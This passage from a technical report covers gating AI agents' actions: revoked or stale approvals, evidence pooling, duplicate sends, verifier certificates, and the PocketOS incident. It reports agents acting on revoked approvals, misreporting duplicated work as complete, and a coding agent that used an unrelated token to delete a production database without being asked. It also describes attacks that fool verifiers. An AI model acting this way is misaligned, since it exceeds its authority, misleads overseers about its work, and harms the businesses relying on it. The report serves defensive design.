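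The export to the auditor does not need such a trial. If sending the records to the wrong person would cost $1 million, the expected loss would be $100 per request even if only one claim in 10,000 were false. Looking up the director's approval should cost much less than that.

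## Whether an approval covers this exact action and still holds

The export of customer 4417's data may be unauthorized even if the gate finds a genuine record of the director's approval. She may have approved sending one year of invoices, when the agent is about to send seven years of all the customer's records. Or she may have approved this exact export on Monday and withdrawn her approval on Tuesday, an hour before the agent sent the file.

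An approval may not cover the exact action, or may no longer hold, whether it came from a database, a model's reading of the conversation or a person's click, because some time always passes between the approval and the action. Auto mode's classifier, for example, sometimes treated approval of one action as covering a similar one later in the session.

### Seventeen approvals that failed in released products

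Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories (public notices of flaws a vendor has fixed) about Claude Code, the code editor Cursor, and OpenClaw, an agent that runs commands on its user's machines. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered, although nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, the product kept relying on an approval after a change that should have ended it.

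In one of the 12, OpenClaw's approval prompt left out some of a command's arguments, so the user approved less than what ran. In another, an approval to run a command on one machine also let it run on a different one. Claude Code had a similar flaw, where a user could approve one exact version of a plugin and it could install the newest code from a branch with the same name as that version.

GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes an approval that could stop matching what OpenClaw ran. A user approved the command "sh ./script.sh", which runs whatever the file contains. Someone could then rewrite the file, and OpenClaw would run the new contents under the old approval. Comparing the command with the approved text would not have revealed the change, because the command itself stayed the same.

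MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) records a similar flaw in Cursor. After a user approved a harmless tool server from a shared project, an attacker who could edit the project could replace the server's command with a malicious one, and Cursor would run it without asking again. The security company Tenable explains that Cursor had tied the approval to the server's name instead of its contents. Since version 1.3, Cursor has asked for approval again when the server's entry changes.

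A fix can also miss cases. OpenClaw began checking that a script still matched the approved one, but only for a fixed list of programs that run scripts. According to OSV's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53*, commands that used other programs, such as "tsx ./run.ts", skipped the check until a later release.

Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro sorted them himself. The advisories show that these failures occur in released products, but not how often. He also examined LangChain and OpenHands, two widely used toolkits for building agents. After a person approves a call, neither toolkit rereads the approval or the state of the outside world before running the call.

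### Five kinds of evidence for one action

Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule called commit-time authorization, or CTA. At the moment an action takes effect, at least one complete and current justification must authorize that exact action. A justification has five slots:

| Slot | What it must establish | For customer 4417's export |
|---|---|---|
| Grant (g) | Someone entitled to do so has permitted this exact action, and the permission is still live | The director's approval |
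| Premise (P) | The outside facts behind the permission still hold | The engagement letter is still the version the director read |
| Dependency (O) | Everything that must happen first has happened | The job that assembles the file has finished |
| Binding (b) | The request at the sink is the one the grant covers | The address and the file's fingerprint match the approved ones |
| Eligibility (e) | The route to the action is still open | Nobody has cancelled the task |

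Every policy must require a grant and a binding. The other three slots are optional, because some actions have no prerequisites or don't depend on outside facts.

A justification J = (g, P, O, b, e) is valid for an exact action c if it passes eight tests:

Valid(J) = Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(g, c) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(O) ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e)

The symbol ∧ means "and". Shape requires one entry for each slot in the policy. Trusted requires each entry to be signed by a system that the policy trusts for that slot, so the approval service can sign the entry for the grant but not the one for the letter's version. Coherent requires all the entries to belong to the same justification. The last five tests apply to individual slots, and trusted code runs them against the authorization state at the moment of the write.

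The gate may have several justifications to choose from, and CTA holds if any one of them is valid:

CTA = there is a J such that Valid(J)

If a director withdraws her approval but a second director has separately approved the same export, the export can go ahead on the second approval. Allowing this reduces false blocks.

### How two invalid approvals can look like one valid approval

The rule requires a single justification to fill every slot. A gate that looks for a current entry in each slot separately can make a mistake that Santos-Grueiro calls evidence pooling. His example is a change to a support ticket:

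1. The ticket is at version 7, and its owner gives approval 3 for the change.
2. Someone edits the ticket, which moves it to version 8.
3. The owner gives approval 4 for the same change at version 8.
4. The owner revokes approval 4. Approval 3 is still live.

| | Is the grant live? | Does the premise name the current version? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it names version 7 | Invalid |
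| Approval 4 | No | Yes, it names version 8 | Invalid |
| Slot-by-slot check | Yes, from approval 3 | Yes, from approval 4 | Wrongly passes |

No approval still in force covers the change at version 8. Both entries in the last row are genuine and current, but the owner gave approval 3 before the edit and withdrew the only approval that accounted for the edit.

The Coherent test catches this because each signed entry carries the identifier of its own justification, and the two identifiers differ. In a constructed test with LangChain, the gate refused the pooled evidence when the Coherent test was in place and allowed the write when it was removed. A company can also avoid the problem by writing the ticket version into the approval record, so there is nothing to combine.

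Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that every justification CTA accepts contains a live grant given at the current version. The proof assumes that the policy requires a premise, that no two justifications share an identifier, and that the issuing systems issue correct entries. If the approval service mistakenly paired approval 3 with version 8, the pair would pass every test. None of the 17 advisories involves pooling, so it is not yet clear whether pooling happens outside constructed examples.

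### Why the check has to be part of the write

An approval can be withdrawn after a gate correctly checks it but before the action happens. If the gate checks the director's approval at noon and the mail server sends the file two seconds later, she could withdraw the approval within those two seconds. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. Checking the approval closer to the send leaves less time for a withdrawal, but one can still happen.

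To close the gap, the sink has to make the check atomic with the write, so that nothing can change between them. A database can do this by locking the approval and the ticket, checking both, making the change and then releasing the locks. A withdrawal then either takes effect before the check and stops the write, or takes effect after the write has finished.

Many web services already offer a weaker protection by accepting a write only if the record is still at the version the caller last read. This doesn't help when the approval changes and the record doesn't. Santos-Grueiro tested it by having five models send 300 requests to a ticket service while a separate service held the approvals. The version check let through every change whose approval the owner had revoked. Rereading both services just before the write stopped changes whose approval had already ended, but not those whose approval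 ended after the reread.

Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, independently tested which facts the final check must cover. A program altered the situation after the gate had approved each of 10,302 proposed actions. The alterations made 4,403 of the actions invalid and left 5,899 valid:

| What the gate checked | Invalid actions that ran |
|---|---|
| Everything, but only before the change | 100% |
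| At the write, only that the action was the approved one | 60.5% |
| At the write, only the authorization state | 39.0% |
| At the write, both | 0% |

All four gates let every valid action through. The 100% result follows from the design, since a gate that never rechecks can't detect a later change. The middle rows are more informative because they show that matching the action and rechecking the permission catch different failures.

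Shu then tried the full gate on attacks that another research group had written, and 25% of the invalid actions ran. An atomic check protects only the facts that its policy lists, and some of those attacks broke rules that Shu's gate had no information about, such as where a piece of data had come from. Shu's own reconstruction of a gate like Santos-Grueiro's let through 44.5%. Santos-Grueiro replies that the reconstruction used a different policy and sink, and that the attacks tested additional rules.

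### Carrying an approval between services

A single database can lock an approval and a ticket together, but the system that holds the director's approval can't lock a mail server. Santos-Grueiro solves this with a reservation, which works as follows:

1. The gate finds a complete justification and sends it to the approval service.
2. The approval service checks it and issues a signed reservation. This names the exact action, the version of the record and an expiry time, and carries a number that works only once.
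3. The sink checks the reservation and the record's version. It marks the number as used in the same transaction that makes the change.
4. If anyone presents the reservation again, the sink refuses it.

The drawback is that the reservation stays valid if the owner revokes the approval. In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, with expiry at tick 12. The owner revoked the approval at tick 11, but the sink would still accept the reservation at tick 12. It refused the reservation at tick 13. In general, an action can run on a revoked approval for as long as the reservation lasts, plus twice the largest error in the two services' clocks.

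A company can therefore limit the risk by making reservations short. In a test with 16 programs working at once on different records, about 96% of the actions finished with reservations that lasted 100 milliseconds, and at least 99.69% finished with 300 milliseconds. But when one client program handled all 16 streams of work, using a reservation typically took 342 milliseconds, so almost none succeeded within 100 milliseconds.

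Longer reservations can't help when many agents change the same record. When 16 requests for one ticket arrived together, only one succeeded, because the first change created a new version of the ticket and made the other 15 requests out of date.

CommitGate, the program that selects the justification, made the admission step 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds slower on average than a simpler, custom-coded authorizer applying the same policy. The complete path took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Apart from this delay, most of that time went to issuing and using the reservation, which both versions did.

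Reservations work only if the sink can read them, and an outside mail provider usually can't. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) sorts sinks into three levels. At level A, the sink checks the condition atomically with the write. At level B, the gate checks just before it sends the request, which leaves a gap between the check and the write. At level C, the gate can only observe the effect afterwards. He and Yu also note that revoking an approval can't recall a request the sink has already accepted. For an email to the auditor, the company may have to accept level B and keep the gap as short as possible.

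### What agents do when an approval lapses during a task

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice such changes themselves. Five models worked through 18 tasks on simulated services, with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how many runs without a protective gate ended with the task complete but unauthorized:

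| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because a cybersecurity filter in Anthropic's service blocked many of its requests. The blocked requests were concentrated in certain tasks, so the remaining runs are not a random sample.

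The high numbers in the "no signal" column partly reflect the design. In 22 of the 36 runs, the owner withdrew the approval or closed the route and the agent had no way to find out, so any agent that finished the task would have acted without authority. The other 14 runs are a fairer test, because rereading the records would have revealed what had changed. GPT still made the unauthorized change in 8 of them, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 it answered.

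A notice nearly solved the problem for the three strongest models. A status tool helped only if the model used it. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, and Sonnet in only 12. A notice can also arrive too late. In 12 of its 15 unauthorized runs with a notice, Qwen had already sent the write together with the preparatory step.

Warnings can also make a model too cautious. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the models saw the result of a validity check and had to proceed or stop without looking anything up. GPT proceeded with four of the 215 actions flagged as invalid but also stopped all 54 valid ones. Qwen proceeded with all 54 valid actions and 207 of the invalid ones.

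### Successful tasks without authority

Ordinary measures of success can hide these failures. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of the τ²-bench simulation, added an approval that the account's owner could revoke, and revoked it just before the agent's first change. Without protection, Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made the unauthorized change in all three of their runs, and τ-bench's official scorer gave every run full credit.

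The scorer checks only whether the final database matches the expected one, and it did, so a high score on such a benchmark doesn't show that an agent was authorized to act. The same four models all refrained from acting when they saw a notice of the revocation.

In the coding tests, agents running on OpenHands had to fix two real bugs in a software library, test the repair and publish it. After an agent read the approval to publish to production, the version that customers use, the release owner revoked the approval without telling the agent. When only the code's version was checked, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production without authority in all 12 of their runs, and their code passed the tests each time. When the publishing step checked the approval, no change with a revoked approval went through, and the check did not stop any of 12 authorized changes.

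In 11 of the 12 runs in which the gate refused, the agent then published to a separate test area, where it had separate approval to publish. In the other run, it stopped. The release instructions named the test area as the fallback, so the runs show that these models can use a permitted alternative they are given, but not that they would find one themselves. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence.

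Even a perfectly attentive model can't prevent every case. When an agent requests a sensitive call, LangChain pauses for a person's answer, then runs the call without giving the model a turn in between. Santos-Grueiro changed the ticket or the approval during that pause in 23 runs, and LangChain applied all 28 pending writes. His gate blocked all 28 in matching runs.

### What the zeros depend on

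The gate and the program that labels the results apply the same rule, so the protected path is safe by construction. The absence of unauthorized actions behind the gate shows that the code follows the rule in the cases tested, but it is not a finding about agents. If the rule left something out, both programs would miss it.

The proofs likewise assume that every protected action passes through the sink, that the systems issuing evidence are honest, and that the policy lists every relevant fact. They cover a mathematical model, not the Python services that ran in the tests.

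A policy that makes approvals depend on too many facts blocks valid actions. In one comparison, the gate tied each approval to a counter that rose whenever anything in the service changed. It refused all nine harmless cases, including one in which someone had revoked an approval for a different action. When each approval depended only on facts relevant to its own action, the gate allowed all nine and still refused the six invalid cases. For customer 4417, an export approval should lapse if someone changes the engagement letter's scope, but probably not if they correct its page numbers.

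Santos-Grueiro also wrote CXI, the design that controls how values from documents reach protected fields. Both designs end with a check at the sink, but because they share an author, they are not independent support for the idea. Shu proposes a similar design, and so do He and Yu.

### When one approval causes two sends

An agent can act twice on a single valid, current approval. Suppose it sends customer 4417's records and the mail service doesn't respond in time, so the agent can't tell whether the message went out. If it tries again, the auditor may receive two copies, and if it gives up, the auditor may receive none. A duplicate export may do little harm, but a duplicate payment usually does.

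Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied this in 25,930 simulated runs with nine models. The results for the six strongest models depended on what had happened to the original request:

| What happened to the original request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It worked, but the confirmation got lost | 0.5% |
| It worked, but the service reported an error | 8% |
| It was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds later | 56% |
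| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

When the confirmation of an action gets lost, strong models do well because they check whether the action happened before repeating it. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of these cases. If the request is still on its way, however, the check finds nothing and the agent may send the request again. GPT-6 Astra made this mistake in 25% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 68%.

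Li proves that no amount of checking can guarantee that an agent sends data exactly once. Suppose the agent sends records to an auditor at noon and gets no answer. The request may have been lost, or it may be waiting in a queue to go out at 12:10. Until then, the sent folder looks the same either way. An agent that always finishes the job must eventually resend a lost request. If it does so at 12:05, it will also resend a queued one, because it can't tell the two apart, and the auditor will receive two copies.

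Waiting works if the agent knows the longest possible delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a program that waited two minutes before checking completed the action exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting for an hour achieved this in only 84% of runs, and the average run took about 50 minutes.

A better remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent sends with the request and repeats with every retry. The service acts on each key at most once. When Li gave four models a version of the services in which every write accepted a key, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The models attached keys in 98% of runs without further help. All remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off their first request or changed it for the retry.

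The key must therefore identify the action and stay the same across attempts. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a rounded timestamp. The software should store this key and reuse it for retries. If it recomputes the key after the agent rewords its email or the timestamp rounds to a new value, the key will be different and the service will accept the second copy.

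Another defence is to make each approval single-use. In He and Yu's design, the gate marks the approval as used before it sends anything. In one test, the change took effect but the response failed. The gate recorded the outcome as unknown and rejected the agent's second attempt, even though it had a new request number. In another test, 32 simultaneous calls presented the same approval, and only one change went through. These tests used a simulated target on one computer.

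Marking an approval as used before the agent acts risks a missed action instead of a duplicate one. If the first message never left, customer 4417's auditor gets nothing until someone establishes that and the director approves the export again. For a payment or a deletion, a missed action is usually the better error. This method can't prevent a duplicate when the network delivers one request twice; only the sink can. And if the director approves the same export twice by mistake, the gate allows two exports.

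An agent's report that it completed a task doesn't show that it acted only once. In Li's main tests, 1,279 runs produced a duplicate, and the agent reported completing the task in 90% of them. The agents also did not take more care with irreversible actions. They repeated these without checking in 9.6% of cases, compared with 6.3% for reversible actions, a difference that could be due to chance.

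### How fresh the evidence has to be

Where the sink can't check an approval as part of the write, someone has to decide how old the evidence may be. A rough calculation shows what is at stake. If r is the rate at which approvals lapse, w is the time between the check and the action, and L is the loss from acting on a lapsed approval, the expected loss per action is about:

r × w × L

Suppose one approval in 1,000 lapses each day, and a wrongful export would cost $1 million. If the gate accepts a check that is a day old, the expected loss is $1,000 per export. If the check is ten seconds old, the expected loss falls to about 12 cents. For a $100 refund, the expected loss is only 10 cents even with a day-old check.

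The calculation assumes that approvals lapse at a steady rate, which may be wrong. A director often withdraws an approval because she notices a mistake in it, so withdrawals may cluster in the minutes after approval, when the agent is also most likely to act. Facts also change at different speeds. An engagement letter may stay the same for a year, but a lawyer can place a legal hold on the customer's records at any time.

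None of these experiments measures how often approvals lapse in ordinary work, because the researchers caused the changes themselves. A company could measure this without blocking any actions by recording, for each type of action, when the gate checked each fact, when the action took effect and every change to those facts in between. It could then calculate how many actions would have run on lapsed evidence if the gate had accepted checks that were ten seconds, an hour or a day old.

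Staff would judge whether each change should have stopped the action, without knowing how the action turned out. Their judgments would separate changes that matter, such as a withdrawn approval, from those that don't, such as a corrected page number. They would also show how many legitimate actions a stricter limit would block. If one approval in 1,000 lapses before the agent uses it, the company would need to study about 100,000 actions to observe 100 lapses, and more to set separate limits for exports, deletions and payments.

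## What to do when evidence is missing or contradictory

An action gate often has to decide before all the evidence is available. Suppose it is checking the export and deletion for customer 4417. The engagement letter is in order, but the legal-hold register doesn't respond, and the customer database and the sales system list different account managers. This evidence isn't enough to establish whether the request is authorized.

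### What each kind of action needs

A gate can detect missing evidence only if someone has listed what the action requires. Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026) call this list an action schema in *Hallucination as Exploit*. Their schema for sending an email requires a trusted recipient, evidence that the user intended the body of the message, and a permitted attachment. For a click, the button must exist at that point on the screen, match the task and come from a safe source. They also wrote schemas for typing, opening a web address and extracting data.

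A fact belongs in a schema if changing that fact alone would change the correct decision. For example, the auditor's address belongs there, but the email's greeting usually doesn't.

Zhang and colleagues have no schema for deletion. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for evaluating voice agents, has a standard for irreversible changes such as cancellations, refunds and grants of access. It faults an agent that makes such a change without a clear sign that the user wanted that specific action, or without first disclosing anything the policy requires, such as a fee. If the rules require the user's confirmation, telling the user afterwards doesn't count.

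With the company's own policies added, the requirements for customer 4417 might look like this:

| Action | What the gate needs to establish |
|---|---|
| Draft an email to the auditor | The user asked for it |
| Send an email with no records attached | The recipient is trusted and the user intended the text |
| Export the records | The same, plus a policy that lets these records leave the company and an engagement that covers them |
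| Delete the account | A closure request for this account, every approval the policy requires, no legal hold or retention rule, and proof that the auditor has the export |

### Certificates in place of the model's word

Zhang and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that act on false information. A model may misread an invoice or misidentify a web page as belonging to the company's bank, then make a call that would have been right if the information were true. This can happen without a planted instruction. In their tests, a safety prompt failed to stop 51% of attacks that used planted instructions and 86% of unsafe actions that involved none.

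The evidence-carrying agents design ignores the model's statements about the facts. Separate programs called verifiers examine the page and issue certificates, each recording a fact's type, value, location on the page and source, as well as the verifier, a confidence score, the time and a trust label. For example, a program that reads text from images might certify with 0.93 confidence that a page contains the words "Pay Vendor A" and label them untrusted. The certificate is evidence that the words are on the page, but it does not authorize the agent to follow them.

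The gate then follows three rules:

1. It allows the action only if every fact in the schema has a certificate with enough confidence and trust.
2. It asks if the evidence is incomplete and the action is reversible.
3. It blocks if the evidence contradicts the action, or if a required record of where something came from is missing.

These rules don't expressly cover an irreversible action with incomplete evidence. Such an action fails the conditions for both allowing and asking, so the gate presumably blocks it. Supporters of human confirmation would instead ask a person at that point, and Zhang and colleagues also want companies to keep human confirmation for deletions, payments and messages to outsiders.

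The two positions are compatible if the gate relies on a person only for evidence she can supply. The account manager can confirm that she wants the export, but her approval can't establish that an unregistered address belongs to the auditor.

### How well the certificates worked

Zhang and colleagues tested the design in several ways, which differ in how much they prove:

| Test | Source of the certificates | Unsafe actions allowed | Legitimate tasks completed |
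|---|---|---|---|
| 7,488 tasks from existing benchmarks | Correct certificates that the researchers supplied | 0 of 4,805 | 100% |
| 200 constructed tasks | Verifiers reading the content | 0 of 140 | 100% |
| 120 tasks in a live browser | Verifiers reading the content | 0 of 85 | 85.7% |
| 1,700 attacks on the verifiers | Verifiers after four repairs | 0 of 1,700 | Not tested |

The benchmark result shows only that the gate's code follows its rules, because the certificates were assumed to be correct. The constructed and browser tasks are better evidence, although the samples are small. With no failures in 140 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.7%.

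Before the repairs, 15% of the attacks on the verifiers got past the gate. After the researchers fixed the weaknesses they had found, none did, but they tested largely the same kinds of attack, so this result is weak evidence about new ones. When they removed the repair against lookalike letters in images, every attack of that type got through again.

Much of the protection came from comparing the results of different verifiers. One reads the page's code, another the image on the screen, and a third the description that browsers provide for screen readers. The gate treats a source as trusted only if at least one verifier confirms it and none contradicts it. When the gate used only one verifier, 40% of the attacks based on false facts succeeded.

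If three verifiers are each fooled 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be fooled in about 1 in 1,000 cases. But an attacker who controls a web page can influence everything the verifiers read, so their errors may not be independent. In one test, a coordinated attack on unrepaired verifiers succeeded in all 100 attempts.

Zhang and colleagues also give an upper limit on the chance that the model's unsupported claims lead the gate to allow an action it should have stopped:

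Pr(wrongly allowed) ≤ δ_schema + δ_impl + Σ ε_p

δ_schema is the chance that the schema omits a fact that matters, δ_impl is the chance that the action bypasses the gate, and ε_p is the chance that a verifier wrongly certifies fact p. The sum covers every unsupported fact in the schema. With two such facts at 1% each, a 2% chance of an omission and a 0.1% chance of a bypass, the limit is 4.1%.

The largest risk may be that a schema omits a relevant fact. When GPT-5.4 wrote schemas for 12 new tools, it listed only 46% of the 50 facts that experts had identified. Further testing and an expert's review raised this to 100%, but experts had also written the list used to measure it.

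The researchers also tried GPT-5.4 as a judge in place of the gate. It allowed 99% of unsafe actions and 85% of safe ones. This is worse than guessing, so the test may have presented the actions misleadingly. The result is therefore weak evidence against model judges in general.

### A failed lookup is not a "no"

Before an agent deletes customer 4417's account, the gate must confirm that no legal hold applies. It can do so only if the legal-hold register responds and the response covers this customer. If the software treats a timeout as an empty list of holds, the check will pass during an outage even if a hold exists.

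Some policy software can allow an action because evidence is missing. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, skips any policy that fails with an error, such as one that tries to read an absent field. If the skipped policy forbids deletion under a legal hold, a general permission to delete will still apply. Whoever writes the policy has to handle the missing field explicitly.

Guerin and Guerin's KAIJU system (2026) runs an agent's plans and can check with an outside service whether the agent may use a particular resource. If the service doesn't respond in time, KAIJU denies the action. Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuide instead lets the agent proceed when its verifier fails.

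Denial is the better default for an export or deletion, because waiting an hour rarely does much harm. But the gate should record why the evidence is missing. If the register is down, the gate can retry later without involving staff. If the register works but the engagement letter isn't on file, someone may need to upload it. If the auditor has no engagement, the export should not go ahead at all. Staff who see the same "denied" message in all three cases will soon look for a way around the gate.

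### When two records disagree

Suppose customer 4417 has asked the company to delete the account, but the company's lawyers have placed a legal hold on its records. Both records are genuine and current. There are four common ways to resolve a conflict like this:

| Rule | Where it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A prohibition overrides any permission | A closure request against a legal hold | Nobody lifted the hold when the case ended |
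| The authoritative source wins | Two systems that name different account managers | The authoritative system is out of date |
| The newest record wins | Two versions of one document in one system | An attacker or a careless employee wrote the newest version |
| A person decides | Conflicts that nobody anticipated | The person lacks the authority, or approves without reading |

XACML, a standard language for access policies, offers several rules for resolving conflicts between policies. Under one of them, "deny overrides", a single policy that forbids an action defeats any number that permit it. Cedar, another policy language, always applies this rule. Anthropic's auto mode is similar in that it applies a user's written "deny" and "ask" rules before its classifier evaluates the action.

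When two KAIJU policies apply, the agent may use any tool that either one lists, but if they set different limits on a tool's effects, the lower limit applies. For example, if one policy lets the agent write and delete through the command line and the other only lets it write, the agent can't delete through it. Adding a policy can still widen what the agent may do, because a tool only has to be listed in one policy to be available.

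Giving prohibitions priority is right for the legal hold, because the company can delete the account later but can't restore destroyed evidence. It doesn't resolve the conflict between the two account manager entries, because neither entry is a prohibition. The company has to decide in advance which system is authoritative for each fact. For account managers, that is probably the customer database, and the sales system's entry should then count only as a sign that something needs correcting.

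When records in different systems conflict, an agent shouldn't trust one just because it is the newest. An email giving a new address for the auditor may be more recent than the supplier register, but it could come from a fraudster. Within the register, the latest version should normally replace the earlier one, provided the agent can't edit the register.

When these rules don't settle a case, a person with the relevant knowledge or authority should decide. For example, an account manager may know which of two addresses is right, but only the legal department can lift a legal hold.

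Letting any single objection stop an action is cautious, but it can also block legitimate actions. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, one verifier that wrongly marks a source as untrusted blocks the action even if the other two are right. An attacker who can't obtain an export might still be able to prevent legitimate exports.

### A withdrawn approval is not a prohibition

A gate can easily be set up to wrongly treat a lapsed permission as a conflict. If one director withdraws her approval, a colleague's separate approval can still authorize the export, but a gate that blocks exports on any negative record would stop it unnecessarily.

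If the director had instead written, "Do not send these records to this auditor," that would be a prohibition, and it should override her colleague's approval if she has the power to issue it. Treating her message as only a withdrawal would allow an export she had forbidden.

If an approval system offers only a "reject" button, it may not show whether the director is withdrawing their own approval or forbidding the action. The company could replace it with a separate button for each. The gate would then look for another approval in the first case and stop in the second.

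### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes the incident. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the company's system, when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

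The agent needed an access token to delete the volume, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The agent used it to send Railway a single command, which deleted the volume holding the live database in nine seconds.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the live system used the same volume. It also acknowledged that nobody had asked it to delete anything. A model's explanation of its behaviour isn't a reliable record of the cause, although this one fits the known facts.

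The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

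Railway's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches Crane's on the main events but differs on two points. Both men had a stake in how the story was told. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens were available and this one had the widest access. He concedes that Railway's setup page didn't make the choice clear. Crane also believed the deletion had destroyed the recent backups. Abdelwahab says it only made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies at another site.

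In a March post on auto mode, Anthropic had described both mistakes that Cursor's agent made. One was searching for other tokens after a login error, and the other was mistaking a shared resource for a test resource. The agent's written instructions also prohibited destructive commands. Railway's service received a valid token and a well-formed request, and could not detect that the agent was guessing.

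A check that required a user request and a record showing that only staging used the volume would have stopped the deletion, because both were missing. Railway could have looked up for itself whether only staging used the volume.

Crane called for confirmations that an agent can't complete, and suggested typing the volume's name or approving a message on another device. An agent can type a name, so only approval on a separate device meets his requirement. Prisma's database tools block the most destructive commands from agents they detect until a person consents, but this check doesn't stop agents that the tools fail to detect.

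### What a 48-hour undo can replace

In April 2026, Railway kept volumes for 48 hours after a customer deleted them through its website, but deletions through its API, which agents use, took effect at once. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee confirmed this difference to another customer who had lost a volume on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion. Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) that the 48-hour delay now applied to API deletions too.

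This "soft delete" would have prevented most of the harm to PocketOS. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so he could have restored the volume almost immediately. The gate wouldn't have needed to check which systems used the volume.

An undo can stand in for evidence only if someone notices the mistake in time. People will notice when a live database disappears, but other deletions are easier to miss. If an agent wrongly deletes customer 4417's old invoices on a Friday evening, the 48-hour undo window will close on Sunday evening, perhaps weeks before anyone looks for the invoices. Deletions that are easy to miss therefore need a longer window, better evidence at the start, or a message to the owner, such as Railway's email with a link to restore the volume.

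The agent must also be unable to end the recovery window early. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), Railway's support bot tells a customer that the 48-hour window can't be shortened. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a 30-day trash that users can empty at any time. The longer period helps after a mistaken deletion, but an agent with permission to empty the trash could remove that protection in its next step.

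A soft delete has drawbacks even when the deletion is legitimate. Private data stays on the company's disks longer, and the delay can confuse the person or agent who requested the deletion. A Railway customer, meirelon, kept repeating a deletion that had already worked because the volume still appeared in the list (*Detached volumes can't be deleted*).

The company can undo a deletion by keeping a copy of what it removes, but it can't take back exported records. It could allow more time to catch a mistake by holding the email for an hour before sending it, or by sending a link that it can disable before the auditor downloads the file. Neither helps after the records leave, so an export needs complete evidence before it runs.

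### The cost of allowing, asking and blocking

When evidence remains incomplete, a gate can compare the expected cost of each choice. Let:

- **p** be the chance that the action is authorized
- **H** be the harm if it runs without authority
- **B** be the loss from blocking an authorized action
- **c** be the cost of asking a person
- **q** be the share of unauthorized actions that the person catches

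The expected losses are then:

- Allow: (1 − p) × H
- Block: p × B
- Ask: c + (1 − p) × (1 − q) × H

In a hypothetical case, an action has a 99% chance of being authorized, blocking an authorized action costs $50, and asking a person costs $5. The person catches either all unauthorized actions or 13.6% of them, the rate among the paid testers in Anthropic's study.

| Choice | Harm of $200 | Harm of $200,000 |
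|---|---|---|
| Allow | $2.00 | $2,000 |
| Block | $49.50 | $49.50 |
| Ask someone who catches every bad action | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Ask someone who catches 13.6% | $6.73 | $1,733 |

The gate should allow the action when $200 is at stake, regardless of which reviewer is available. When $200,000 is at stake, it should send the action to a perfect reviewer if there is one, but block it if the only reviewer available has a catch rate of 13.6%.

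At the higher figure, asking beats blocking only if the reviewer catches at least about 97.8% of bad actions. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, even the volunteers who saw the consequence of each action spelled out caught only about 76%. For a reviewer who catches 13.6%, asking is the cheapest choice only when the harm is between about $3,700 and $5,150.

The formula leaves out the cost of a person refusing a good action. In Yan's experiment, people who were asked to approve every action refused about 6% of the actions their tasks required. At that rate, asking would cost about $3 more per action here, which doesn't change any of the choices in the table.

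More evidence can change whether an action should be allowed. Suppose an action would lose the company $200,000 if it were unauthorized, and the authorization check finds the auditor's address in the supplier register. If this raises the chance that the action is authorized from 99% to 99.99%, the expected loss from allowing it falls from $2,000 to $20, which is less than the cost of blocking it. The lookup would be worth making even if it cost $25. However, the company would need records of many thousands of past actions to know that the chance was really 99.99%, and an attacker could quickly change it.

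The same method can estimate the value of being able to undo a deletion. Suppose a wrongful deletion costs $200,000 if nobody notices it, but only $1,000 in lost business if the owner notices and the data is restored. If the owner notices 95% of the time, the average harm from a wrongful deletion falls to $10,950, and the expected loss from allowing the deletion is about $110. Blocking still costs less. The owner would have to notice about 98% of wrongful deletions for the undo to justify allowing the deletion on this evidence.

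### Whether to tell the agent why
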